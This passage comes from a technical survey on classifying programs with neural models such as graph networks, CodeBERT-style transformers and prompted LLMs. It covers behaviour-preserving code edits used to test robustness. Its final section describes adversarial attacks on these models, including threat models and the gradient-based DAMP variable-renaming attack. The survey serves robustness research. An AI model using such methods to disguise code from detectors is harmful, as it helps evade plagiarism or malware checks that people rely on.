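After five layers, each node's vector can reflect parts of the program up to five edges away. Puri and colleagues found that eight or ten layers did no better, possibly because repeated mixing makes the nodes' vectors too similar. They also added a virtual node, which provides a shortcut between distant parts of the program. A GIN with a virtual node scored 96.4% on C++1400, their best result on that benchmark. Five training runs took 208 hours in total, while the token-counting classifier trains in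 minutes.

Puri and colleagues also built graphs whose edges connect instructions by the order in which they run and the data they share. Using these graphs instead of parse trees with the same type of network raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on Java250 but lowered it from 93.8% to 87.8% on Python800.

### Pre-trained transformers

Unlike the networks described so far, which learn mainly from the labelled programs, a pre-trained transformer first learns from a large amount of unlabelled code. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens in layers. In each layer, it computes how much weight each token should give to every other token, then combines their vectors using those weights. The vector for a variable's last use can therefore include information taken directly from its declaration many lines earlier.

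In masked language modelling, the most common pre-training task, some of a program's tokens, often 15%, are hidden and the model has to predict them. Given `total = total + ___;` inside a loop over `i`, it should assign a high probability to `i`. *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 pre-training tasks. In some, only identifiers are hidden, and in one, the model has to decide whether each token is an identifier. GraphCodeBERT, a widely used model, also has to predict missing edges in a data-flow graph, which shows where each variable's value comes from.

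Fine-tuning then adds an output layer with one score per class and continues training on the labelled programs with the same cross-entropy loss. Puri and colleagues pre-trained a model called C-BERT on 10,000 popular C projects from GitHub and fine-tuned it for five epochs on each benchmark. It scored 98.4% on POJ-104, 97.4% on Java250 and 97.1% on Python800.

C-BERT did worse than the graph networks on the two C++ benchmarks. Puri and colleagues inspected programs by hand and suggest two reasons: C++ contestants often use short, uninformative variable names, and many paste the same constants and data structures into every solution, needed or not. If the first reason is right, C-BERT's better scores on other benchmarks depend partly on descriptive names.

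Program length may also matter, though none of these studies tested it separately. C-BERT discards everything after the first 512 tokens, so a long block of pasted code at the top can push the solution out of its input. C++1400 has the longest programs of the four benchmarks, averaging 472 parse-tree nodes, compared with 232 in Python800.

### Scores on CodeNet and POJ-104

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, on unedited programs from CodeNet's benchmarks. The first four rows are Puri and colleagues' results from 2021. The last two come from *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, which fine-tuned existing transformers in 2026 as a baseline for its own training method.

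| Classifier | Java250 | Python800 | C++1000 | C++1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | 71.0 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Convolution over tokens | 89.5 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| Best graph network on parse trees | 93.3 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| C-BERT | 97.4 | 97.1 | 93.8 | 91.8 |
| CodeBERT (2026 run) | 97.8 | 98.9 | Not tested | 89.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT (2026 run) | 98.0 | 99.1 | Not tested | 89.7 |

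*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* describes classification as nearly saturated on its benchmarks. This fits Java250 and Python800, but on C++1400 its transformers misclassify about one in ten programs, while the 2021 graph network misclassified fewer than one in 25. The 2026 study splits the data as Puri and colleagues did, so the split is unlikely to explain the gap of almost seven percentage points. Its transformers kept only 400 tokens of each program, even fewer than C-BERT, which is consistent with the explanation based on length.

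The four baseline transformers in the 2026 study scored within 0.4 points of each other on each benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so their order means little. Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret because, as Niu and colleagues point out, published models differ in size and training data as well as in pre-training tasks. For example, one was trained on 230 million functions and another on 8.35 million. Niu and colleagues therefore retrain the models under matching conditions. They compare encoder-only and full transformers separately because full transformers are twice the size.

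POJ-104 has the longest series of results:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on node counts | 52.0 | Mou and colleagues |
| RBF SVM on node counts | 83.9 | Mou and colleagues |
| Tree-based convolution | 94.0 | Mou and colleagues |
| Graph network on compiled code | 95.95 | Higgins and Alvarez |
| C-BERT, fine-tuned | 98.41 | Puri and colleagues |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 98.51 | *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* |
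| GraphCodeBERT, fine-tuned | 98.68 | *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* |
| LLM Compiler (13 billion weights), not fine-tuned | 98.46 | Higgins and Alvarez |

The last row comes from a less compute-intensive way of using a large language model. Higgins and Alvarez leave the model's weights unchanged. They split each program into chunks, take the model's internal vectors for each chunk, and train a much smaller network to combine the vectors and choose a label. They do this for both the source code and its LLVM intermediate representation. They also had to delete file names from the compiler's output because the names could reveal the label.

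Higgins and Alvarez got their best result with LLM Compiler, a model pre-trained on 546 billion tokens of intermediate representation and assembly code. Its error rate was 1.54%, which they describe as a new record. The previous best in their comparison, a model called FAIR, had an error rate of 1.75%, a difference of about 19 programs on a test set of 9,008. They chose LLM Compiler from seven language models by its test error, which favours it slightly. Their comparison covers models that use compiled code and leaves out fine-tuned source-code transformers, which had reached about the same accuracy by 2021. The results for those transformers are only roughly comparable, because Higgins and Alvarez dropped the 7,160 programs that did not compile.

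Larger models did not always do better in this setup. CodeLlama had a slightly higher error rate with 70 billion weights (2.31%) than with 7 billion (2.11%). Fine-tuning appears to matter more. CodeBERT's error rate was 5.63% with its weights left unchanged and about 1.5% after fine-tuning, similar to that of a model a hundred times its size.

Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about large models in *Modeling Code*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, to predict POJ-104 labels from source code. It made more errors than ProGraML, a graph network that works on compiled code. Higgins and Alvarez's language models, which beat their graph networks, had both source and compiled code as input. Without the compiled code, the error rate of the 7-billion-weight CodeLlama rose to 3.38%, almost the same as the 3.33% they cite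 for ProGraML, while the 70-billion-weight version's fell to 2.00%. The difference in input may therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Nichols and colleagues got their best result by placing a graph network's output before the source code in the language model's input.

### Language models that are only prompted

A general language model can also classify a program without any training on the labels, if a prompt describes the task. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) tested this on methods from open-source Java projects in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*. They showed the model one method at a time and asked whether it implements a named algorithm, using seven algorithms that included bubble sort, binary search and greatest common divisor. The model answered with a score from 0 to 4, and they counted scores at or above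 a chosen threshold as "yes".

The task is yes-or-no, and the correct answer is nearly always "no". Only about 1,040 of the 73,537 methods in the main test implement the algorithm in question, so a model that wrongly accepted 1% of the others would raise about 725 false alarms. The researchers therefore report precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of true implementations found) and F1, which combines them. Neumüller and colleagues argue that contest datasets make recognition too easy because every program in them solves one of the listed problems. A model can then identify matrix transposition from a superficial clue such as the presence of matrix operations, but in ordinary code many methods use matrices without transposing them.

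With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B had F1 scores of 67% to 70%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 75% to 77%, and eight examples were little better than two. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered F1 for two of the three and took up to 66 times as long. All three models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

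The researchers improved the results with static analysis, which examines code without running it. A filter first discards methods that lack the algorithm's typical features, and the language model judges only the rest. For bubble sort, one filter requires a nested loop with array access. The most detailed filters came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (2026, first presented in 2024), which compared hand-written patterns with a prompted CodeLlama. These filters removed 97.5% of the methods and raised F1 to between 78% and 79%. On a smaller held-out set, F1 reached 81% for all three models. The patterns alone scored 74% and 76% on the two sets, better than most of the models with a plain prompt. However, people had to write the patterns for each algorithm, and there were none for transposing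 a matrix.

Neumüller and colleagues also replaced the identifiers with random names. Recall fell from 92% to 88% for GPT-4o mini and from 90% to 85% for Mixtral, so names had helped the models find some implementations. But precision rose by more, and F1 increased by 3 to 10 points across the three models, probably because names had also misled them, for example when a method called `sort` used an algorithm other than bubble sort. A rise in F1 can therefore hide how many individual predictions an edit changed.

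### What a representation leaves out

Every classifier in this section uses a fixed conversion r to turn a program P into an input and a trained function g to map that input to a label, so its prediction is g(r(P)). Some edits turn P into a program P′ for which r(P′) = r(P). These edits cannot change the prediction, however g was trained.

Renaming identifiers cannot affect Mou and colleagues' network, which receives only the 44 node types, or Puri and colleagues' token counts and token sequences, which leave out identifiers. Bui and colleagues also removed names from their trees.

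This immunity comes at a price. If two programs with different labels have the same representation, the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Program A becomes a factorial program with two small changes:

```c
int n, total = 1;         // was: total = 0
...
    total = total * i;    // was: total + i
```

Both versions have a constant and a binary operation in the same positions. If the network receives only node types, its input is the same for both programs. The network's accuracy of 94.0% suggests that most exercises in POJ-104 differ in the overall shape of their solutions, and that few differ only in an operator or a constant.

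The following table lists some edits that cannot affect a prediction, and differences that the classifier cannot use.

| Input | Edits that cannot change the prediction | Differences that are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of selected operators and keywords | Renaming, reordering statements | Constants, names of library functions, order |
| Sequence of the same tokens | Renaming | Constants, names of library functions |
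| Tree of node types | Renaming | Constants, names, `+` versus `*` |
| Full source text, first 400 tokens | Changes after the cut-off that leave the earlier text alone | Everything after the cut-off |

Fine-tuned transformers have no built-in protection against renaming, since names are part of their input and pre-training encourages them to use names. They may learn to ignore misleading names, but only a test can show whether they have. Nichols and colleagues overstate how robust graphs are when they say that two versions of a program that do exactly the same thing would have identical graphs. The graphs match when the compiler happens to translate both versions into the same instructions, but by Rice's theorem no compiler can do so for every equivalent pair.

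Ignoring these differences when comparing robustness can lead to crediting the wrong part of a classifier. Suppose renaming variables leaves a tree network at 94% and lowers a transformer from 98% to 90%. The tree network looks more robust only because renaming doesn't change its input. Renaming wouldn't affect the transformer either if a short script replaced all variable names with `v1`, `v2` and so on before training and testing. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop changes the input of both models and could reverse their ranking.

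Immunity by design is still useful in practice. Students can't fool a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names just by renaming variables, and it doesn't matter to users whether the network or the parser makes this possible. But to support a claim about what a model has learned, researchers should report how often each edit changes the model's input, and calculate a separate prediction change rate for the programs whose inputs changed. If 600 of 1,000 edited programs have unchanged inputs, and 100 of the other 400 get a new label, the overall rate is 10%, but the rate among programs whose inputs changed is 25%.

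## How are programs edited to test a classifier, and what do fixed edits show?

A tool that edits programs usually parses the source code, searches the syntax tree for places where one of its rules applies, and writes out a changed program. The rule for turning `for` loops into `while` loops, for example, applies wherever the tree has a `for` node. Each rule leaves the program's output unchanged only under certain conditions. If the tool doesn't check one of these conditions, the edited program may no longer solve its exercise, and the test then scores the classifier against the wrong label.

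### Common edits and how they go wrong

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, counted 94 different edits in 28 publications. Renaming variables is by far the most common, appearing in 25 of the publications. Twelve publications add dead code, nine convert `for` loops to `while` loops, and five reorder statements. Only one unrolls loops, which means copying the loop body so that each pass does the work of several.

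The table shows the main edits in C.

| Edit | Before | After | The output stays the same if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total = total + i;` | `sum = sum + i;` | the new name is free wherever the old one occurs, and every use changes |
| Loop conversion | `for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) { f(i); }` | `int i = 1; while (i <= n) { f(i); i++; }` | the body has no `continue`, and the surrounding block has no other `i` |
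| Branch reversal | `if (a < b) x = a; else x = b;` | `if (!(a < b)) x = b; else x = a;` | the new condition is the exact opposite of the old one |
| `switch` to `if` | `switch (c) { case 1: x = 5; break; }` | `if (c == 1) { x = 5; }` | no case runs on into the next |
| Operand swap | `a < b` | `b > a` | working out the operands has no side effects |
| Reordering | `x = 1; y = 2;` | `y = 2; x = 1;` | neither statement affects the other |
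| Inserting dead code | `x = 1;` | `x = 1; if (0) { x = 9; }` | the new code never runs, or has no effect |
| Removing dead code | `int u = a + b; x = 1;` | `x = 1;` | nothing uses `u`, and computing it has no side effects |
| Loop unrolling | `for (i = 1; i <= n; i++) f(i);` | `for (i = 1; i + 1 <= n; i += 2) { f(i); f(i + 1); } if (i <= n) f(i);` | `f` does not change `i` or `n`, and no sum overflows |

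Tools choose new variable names in different ways. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses a synonym that suits the context, such as `result` for `total`. Other tools use numbered names such as `var1`, or random strings. Any of these can cause name capture, where the new name already belongs to another variable. Here is Program A, which sums the numbers from 1 to n, after a tool has renamed `total` to `i` without checking whether `i` was already in use.

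```c
int n, i = 0;
scanf("%d", &n);
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    i = i + i;
}
printf("%d\n", i);
```

The program compiles, but inside the loop `i` now refers to the loop counter, so the outer `i` never changes and the program prints 0 for every n.

Loop conversion can cause a similar clash. If a function has two `for` loops that each declare `i`, converting both puts two declarations of `i` in the same block, which C does not allow. Hort and colleagues found the reverse problem in a published tool, which moved the declaration of `i` into the first of two loops and left `i` undeclared in the second.

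Edits to branches can change a program's behavior in less obvious ways. A tool might negate `a < b` by writing `a >= b`, which works for whole numbers. For floating-point numbers, both comparisons are false if either value is NaN, the result of operations such as 0/0, so the edited program takes the wrong branch. Another edit in Asgari and colleagues' catalogue splits `if (a && b)` into `if (a) if (b)`. If the original has an `else`, it now attaches to the inner `if` and no longer runs when `a` is false.

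Side effects are the main danger in reordering statements. `scanf("%d", &n);` and `scanf("%d", &m);` share no variables, but swapping them puts each number in the wrong variable. Removing code carries the same risk. If an unused variable gets its value from `getchar()`, deleting that line leaves an extra character in the input. Five of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues reviewed insert print statements. This may be harmless in a study that ignores output, but an online judge would reject a program that prints an extra line.

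Unrolling produces an incorrect program if the tool omits the leftover pass at the end, which is needed when n is odd. It can also cause overflow, where a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold. With four copies of the body, the loop condition becomes `i + 3 <= n`. For some values of n just below the largest integer, `i + 3` overflows even though the original loop's counter does not.

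### Checking the edited programs

The weakest check is whether the edited program still parses. A stronger check is whether it compiles, which the program with two declarations of `i` does not. The program with the captured name compiles but prints 0 instead of the sum, so any test input exposes the error. Tests can still miss errors. If a tool unrolls Program A without the leftover pass, the result is correct for every even n, so it passes if the judge's only input is 4.

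Only a proof can establish that an edit preserves a program's behaviour on every input. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but researchers can prove once that an editing rule preserves behaviour under stated conditions, then have the tool check those conditions each time it applies the rule. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of edits that comes with such proofs.

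They had found that published edits can change a program's behaviour. They took 39 edits from the code released with four publications, applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and inspected up to 20 results for each edit. For 23 of the 39 edits, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. Since one bad result was enough to reject an edit, the share of broken functions was probably much lower than 23 in 39. Some failures also came from features that are rare in student exercises, such as assembly code inside a C function. Even so, an author's description of an edit as "semantics-preserving" is not enough to establish that it preserves behaviour.

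Whether an edit preserves behaviour can also depend on which inputs are considered. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that a manual check found 58 of 63 edits fully equivalent to the original. The other five changed only the handling of NULL, a pointer to nothing. In one case, the original program crashed when given NULL as the name of a compression method, while the edited program used a default method. The researchers accepted these edits because their test input was never empty.

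Edits that change what a program does can bias a robustness score in either direction. For example, an edit might make a solution to a sum exercise always print 0, even though the code still looks much like a solution. A classifier that keeps the old label is counted as robust, although the label is now wrong, and one that changes its label is penalized. Running edited programs on an online judge's test inputs can catch many such cases, but POJ-104 has no test inputs, so its users have to write their own or use a weaker check.

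### Should edited programs look natural?

An edit can be valid and still produce code that nobody would write. Wang and Christodorescu left adversarial code out of COSET because they wanted to measure how well models capture what ordinary programs do. They chose edits that programmers and compilers already make. One example of what they excluded is malware whose author rewrites it in a randomly generated language and packages it with an interpreter for that language. A model would have to detect the interpreter and infer the language before it could analyze the program. Wang and Christodorescu regard these as separate problems that need their own benchmark.

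Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, tested tools that fix bugs automatically. They worry that unnatural edits, such as renaming the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`, will lead developers to spend their effort on failures that rarely occur in practice. Ten developers judged 1,178 edited programs and considered 58.8% of the edits natural and 19.3% unnatural. Natural edits produced only 52.4% of the edited programs that exposed a lack of robustness.

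These figures support only a weaker version of the argument. Natural edits made up 59% of the edits and 52% of the failures, so they were only slightly less likely than the others to cause a failure. When the test used only natural edits, the tools' results still changed for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs. But this restriction also changed how the tools compared with one another, which matters when choosing between them.

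Naturalness is also hard to measure. Three of the four senior developers whom Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed were unsure what the term meant. An automatic alternative is cross-entropy, which is higher when a language model assigns the code a lower probability. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) used it to confirm that 11 common edits did not make code less natural. Le-Cong and colleagues use the change in cross-entropy after an edit, relative to the original code's cross-entropy. Their measure has an AUC of 0.7, meaning that it ranks a random natural edit above a random unnatural one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

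A security test has to include strange-looking code, because malware writers only need their code to run. Students who copy homework also have to fool the teacher, who might notice a program full of names like `b5saeqw1` even if it gets past the plagiarism detector. The right set of edits therefore depends on who might make them. A study that mixes natural and unnatural edits can be useful for both security and plagiarism detection if it reports the results for each type of edit separately.

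### Measuring the effect of an edit

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test programs correctly. After every program is edited, it gets 120 of those 940 wrong but correctly labels 20 of the 60 it originally got wrong.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 820 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

Accuracy under edits is (820 + 20)/1,000, or 84%, which is 10 percentage points below the clean accuracy of 94%. The drop understates how many predictions the edits broke, because the 20 repaired predictions offset 20 of the 120 broken ones.

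The edit breaks 120 of the 940 originally correct predictions, or 12.8%. When a search chooses the edits, this share is called the attack success rate. It excludes wrong predictions that the edit corrects, and it can make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that starts with only 100 correct predictions and loses five has a rate of 5%.

The prediction change rate counts every changed label, whether or not it was correct. Here it is at least (120 + 20)/1,000, or 14%. It could be as high as 18%, because the 40 programs the classifier got wrong both times may have received a different wrong label after the edit. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the last row of the table in two, which gives five outcomes. Reporting all five lets readers calculate any of these measures.

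Results also depend on which edited programs a study counts. Rabin and colleagues often make several edited versions of a program, one for each place where an edit applies, so programs with many variables count more than once. Some edits rarely apply. *SCRBench* (2026) left out one that would have changed only 3 of its 418 programs.

All these measures use edits that should not change the label, so they cannot detect when a classifier overlooks differences that matter, such as the `i * i` that separates Program C from Program A. SCRBench, which tests reasoning about changes to code, therefore includes edits that change behaviour, such as replacing one arithmetic or comparison operator with another. A classification benchmark could also include such edits if someone labelled the edited programs.

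Real programs may undergo several edits in a row. Worst-case accuracy counts a program as correct only if the model labels every version of it correctly:

```
S_k(P) = P itself and every program that up to k edits can make from P

worst-case accuracy = share of test programs P for which
                      the model is right on every program in S_k(P)
```

Worst-case accuracy equals clean accuracy at k = 0, and it cannot rise as k grows. Suppose there are three possible edits, and each one makes 50 of the classifier's 940 correct predictions wrong and corrects none of its errors. Accuracy is 89% under each edit alone. If the three sets of 50 programs don't overlap, the worst-case accuracy for k = 1 is (940 − 150)/1,000, or 79%.

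Exact worst-case accuracy quickly becomes impractical to compute as k grows. With 20 edits and k = 10, there are about ten trillion sequences, even before counting the different places where each edit could apply. Researchers can search for sequences that cause errors, but the resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A test that needs less computation applies a fixed sequence to every program, as *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* does with its six rewrites. This tests only one edited version of each program, so the resulting accuracy is also an upper bound, possibly a loose one.

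### COSET

COSET was an early attempt to include fixed edits in a classification benchmark. It contains 84,165 programs in Java, C# and Python, each solving one of ten coding problems that range from beginners' exercises to interview questions. Of these programs, 64,165 are for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Fourteen PhD students and exchange scholars spent more than three months grouping the programs by strategy into 38 classes, such as bubble sort and insertion sort. They ignored details such as whether a program sorts in ascending or descending order.

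Wang and Christodorescu tested four models, three of which read source code. GGNN is a graph network, TreeLSTM combines information upwards through the syntax tree, and APNN uses paths between the tree's leaves. The fourth, DyPro, reads execution traces, which record how variables change while a program runs. DyPro had the highest accuracy on unedited programs, 84.7%, followed by GGNN with 75.2%. The three source-code models failed almost completely on programs of more than 100 lines.

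The researchers then applied eight edits. Four are common compiler optimisations: replacing a variable with its known value (propagation), moving a calculation out of a loop if its result is the same on every pass (hoisting), unrolling loops, and removing dead code. The other four are refactorings, changes that programmers make to keep code readable. They include renaming variables, simplifying nested conditions, and removing flags (variables that only control when a loop stops). The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed, excluding programs to which an edit did not apply.

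| Edit | GGNN | APNN | TreeLSTM | DyPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and variable propagation | 4.2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Dead code elimination | 5.6 | 12.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Loop unrolling | 19.1 | 27.7 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Hoisting | 7.8 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Variable renaming | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Nested condition simplification | 13.5 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Control flag removal | 11.0 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
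| Control statement unification | 17.2 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 0.0 |

Loop unrolling changed 14.6% to 27.7% of the predictions of the models that read source code, but only 5.3% of DyPro's. Renaming variables changed 5.4% to 8.4% of the source-code models' predictions. Researchers rename variables far more often than they unroll loops, so the popularity of an edit doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects predictions.

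DyPro's zeros are largely due to its input, since rewriting code without changing what it does barely alters the execution traces. This is the immunity by design described in the previous section. But DyPro needs programs that run and inputs to run them on, and bugs misled it more easily than the other three models. In one program, a mistaken library call returned −1 for every letter, which made the trace unrecognisable. The source-code models still classified that program correctly.

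The table includes predictions that changed from wrong to right. To diagnose errors, Wang and Christodorescu looked for such changes, editing a misclassified program until they found what corrected the prediction. They traced the errors on the chessboard program described earlier to its swapped `row` and `col`, and concluded that the source-code models gave weight to variable names that should not affect the label. Other errors disappeared when they replaced `float` with `double`, turned a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements, or removed a check for invalid input at the start of a function. Some of these diagnostic edits change the program's behaviour. For example, replacing `int` with `long` gives a different result if a sum is too large for an `int`.

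No single line caused the misclassification of one unusual bubble sort. The researchers split the definition of bubble sort into three properties: the running time grows with the square of the array's length, the array ends up sorted, and after i passes the i largest elements are in their final places. They repeated the classification with each property as a label. The source-code models made errors only on the third property, which describes how the algorithm works step by step.

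### Predicting the names of methods

Rabin and colleagues ran a much larger test on a related task, in which a model reads the body of a Java method and predicts its name. They trained code2vec, code2seq and their own version of GGNN on each of three datasets of different sizes. Code2vec and code2seq both work from paths through the syntax tree. The six edits were renaming a variable, swapping independent statements, adding an unused string, converting loops, converting `switch` to `if`, and reversing a Boolean variable along with everything that depends on it. They applied each edit in one place at a time, which produced about 2.8 million edited methods.

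Between 26% and 73% of the predictions changed, depending on the model, dataset and edit. In one example, code2vec correctly named a method `compareTo`, but predicted `getCount` after the parameter `other` was renamed `var0`. Swapping two independent statements changed 65% of code2vec's predictions on average, compared with 29% of GGNN's. GGNN may be less sensitive to statement order because the version used here also receives information about which statements depend on which.

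These rates are far higher than those in COSET. Renaming changed 33% of GGNN's predictions here, compared with 8.4% in COSET. One likely reason is that naming a method is harder than choosing one of 38 labels, and the models were often wrong before the edits. Wrong predictions were much less stable. The edits changed 31% to 62% of GGNN's originally wrong predictions, but only 1.9% to 8.6% of its originally correct ones. The headline range of 26% to 73% is therefore a poor measure of how often an edit makes a model lose a correct answer. The edits did change many of the other two models' correct predictions, up to 43% for code2vec and 36% for code2seq.

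Larger edits usually changed more of code2vec's and code2seq's predictions. In methods from the largest dataset that had at least four variables, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 46% of code2vec's predictions, and renaming three quarters changed 57%. GGNN's rate hardly changed. Training on more data generally made code2vec and code2seq more stable, but GGNN was usually most stable when trained on the smallest dataset.

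### What the literature tests

The review by Asgari and colleagues covers 45 studies published up to September 2024 and lists 121 edits. About 86% of the studies rename identifiers, 64% insert dead code and 58% rewrite loops or branches. Only 6% replace library calls with equivalent ones. Asgari and colleagues think researchers prefer the popular edits because they are easy to implement and unlikely to break a program, and warn that this preference may leave important weaknesses undiscovered. COSET's results for loop unrolling also suggest that the popular edits may miss important weaknesses.

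Only five of the 45 studies classify programs by what they do. Clone detection and method naming are the most common tasks, with 13 studies each. Even studies of the same task are hard to compare, because the 45 papers use more than 60 names for their measures. Three papers report a prediction change rate, and 12 report an attack success rate under various names. Asgari and colleagues recommend that papers give exact formulas and confidence intervals and release every individual prediction. Releasing the predictions would also let others calculate any measure a paper left out.

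### Edits written by a language model

Writing and checking edits by hand takes time, which helps explain why the same few keep appearing. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invent new edits for Python. They showed it five programs and a list of the edits it had already proposed, and asked for a different edit that would work on all five. Repeating this produced 20 new edits, with names such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration".

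The language model then wrote programs that carry out each edit, with 20 candidates per edit. Hooda and colleagues tested the candidates on 1,000 contest programs and kept the one with the highest score:

```
score = average over all programs x of  pass(x) × distance(x, edited x)
```

Here pass(x) is 1 if the edited program passes its unit tests and 0 otherwise. The distance comes from a clone detector and ranges from 0, when it predicts with full confidence that the two programs do the same thing, to 1, when it predicts with full confidence that they do not. A candidate scores well if its edits often keep programs working and make them hard for the detector to match to the originals. Once chosen, it can edit any number of programs without further calls to the language model.

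The new edits vary greatly in how often they work. The best one produced a changed program that passed its tests in 840 of 1,000 cases, and the worst did so in 11, though at least nine edits worked on each program. Hooda and colleagues also compared the language model's implementations of four familiar edits with human ones. They described the results as roughly equal, but the model's version did better on loop conversion (706 against 621 programs) and worse on renaming (760 against 989) and rewriting conditions (458 against 680).

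When edits were combined, the new ones were much more damaging than the familiar ones. Hooda and colleagues searched over ten rounds for the sequence of edits that took each program furthest from its original. With the human versions of the four familiar edits, the average distance according to a fine-tuned CodeBERT was 0.243. It rose to 0.514 with the language model's versions of the same four edits, and to 0.947 with the 20 new ones. For a newer model, EmbeddingGemma, the distance rose from 0.285 with the human edits to 0.803 with the new ones.

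Hooda and colleagues attribute this to diversity. They define the diameter of a set of edits as the greatest distance between any two versions of a program that k edits from the set can produce. Diversity is the diameter of the full set divided by the average diameter when one edit is left out. A value close to 1 means each edit adds little to the others. Extra implementations of the four familiar edits soon added nothing, while the 20 new edits remained diverse.

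These results concern clone detection, but a problem classifier might well have similar weaknesses, because the programs come from contests and two programs count as clones if they solve the same problem. The main doubt is whether the edited programs are valid, since unit tests are the only check. The search selects the versions that look least like the original, which could favour programs with errors that the tests miss. The edits are also not designed to look natural, so the results are more relevant to disguised code than to everyday changes.

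### Prompted language models under fixed edits

For language models that are prompted rather than trained on the labels, most of the evidence comes from tasks similar to problem classification. The most similar is the test by Neumüller and colleagues, described earlier, which replaced the identifiers in Java methods with random names. F1 rose for all three models. According to the paper's text, recall fell by 4 to 5 points for every model, but its table shows that Llama 3.1's recall rose from 80% to 84%, so random names improved both precision and recall for Llama.

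Hiding the names in code lowers a model's accuracy more for some kinds of code than for others. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested how well language models summarise code before and after its names are hidden. For whole classes, which are collections of related methods, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 58.7% and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7% to 76.7%. For contest programs, the average drop was less than three percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.2%. The paper attributes this smaller drop to the names in contest code, which carry little information for models to rely on.

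If that is right, removing names is a mild test on POJ-104 and CodeNet, whose programs come from online judges. A model that passes on these benchmarks could still depend heavily on names in ordinary software. Misleading names are a harder test. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that language models sometimes changed their conclusions about code when renaming removed or contradicted the original meaning, although the code still did the same thing. Spiess and colleagues found that most models were robust to behaviour-preserving edits when predicting what a program prints, with a few unexpected exceptions, notably among the most advanced models.

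## What happens when edits are chosen to mislead the classifier?

Accuracy under a fixed edit is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, because the test covers one edited version of each program. The gap can be large. Suppose each random renaming has a 2% chance of turning a correct prediction into an error. With one renaming per program, 98% of the correct predictions would stay correct. With 100 independent renamings per program, only 0.98^100, or about 13%, would stay correct under all of them. Real attempts aren't independent, because the predictions for some programs stay correct under almost any renaming. But attackers can do better than guessing by using the model's responses to decide what to try next.

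### What the attacker can see

A threat model defines what an attacker knows and is allowed to do. In a robustness study, the researchers act as the attacker, and their results depend heavily on how much information about the classifier they allow themselves to use.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can use gradients to estimate how a change to the program would change the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and look at the output. If the output includes a probability for each class, the attacker can see, for example, that a renaming lowered the probability of "sum" from 99% to 60%, and build on that change. If the output is only the predicted label, both versions look the same, and the attacker learns little from a failed attempt about what to try next.

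The threat model should also include a query budget, the number of programs the attacker may submit. Program A has about a trillion possible renamings, so an attacker with 1,000 queries can try only about one in a billion of them.

Most of these attacks also use the correct label to measure progress, so Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe their work as offline robustness testing, not as an attack on a deployed service. A student disguising homework knows the correct label, but a plagiarism detector is unlikely to show the student its class probabilities.

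### Following the gradient to a new name

The white-box attack in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, called DAMP, changes one variable name. It represents the name as a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, with 1 for the current name and 0 for the rest. It then calculates the slope of the loss for each entry while keeping the model's weights fixed, and moves the list a step of size η:

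```
to get a chosen wrong label:   v′ = v − η × slope of the loss for that wrong label
to get any wrong label:        v′ = v + η × slope of the loss for the correct label
```

The first version lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants, and the second raises the loss for the correct one. Suppose the vocabulary consists of `array`, `i`, `ttypes` and `list`, the current name is `array`, and η is 1. If the slopes for the wanted label are (0.2, −0.1, −3.0, 0.5), the calculation is

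```
(1, 0, 0, 0) − (0.2, −0.1, −3.0, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.1, 3.0, −0.5)
```

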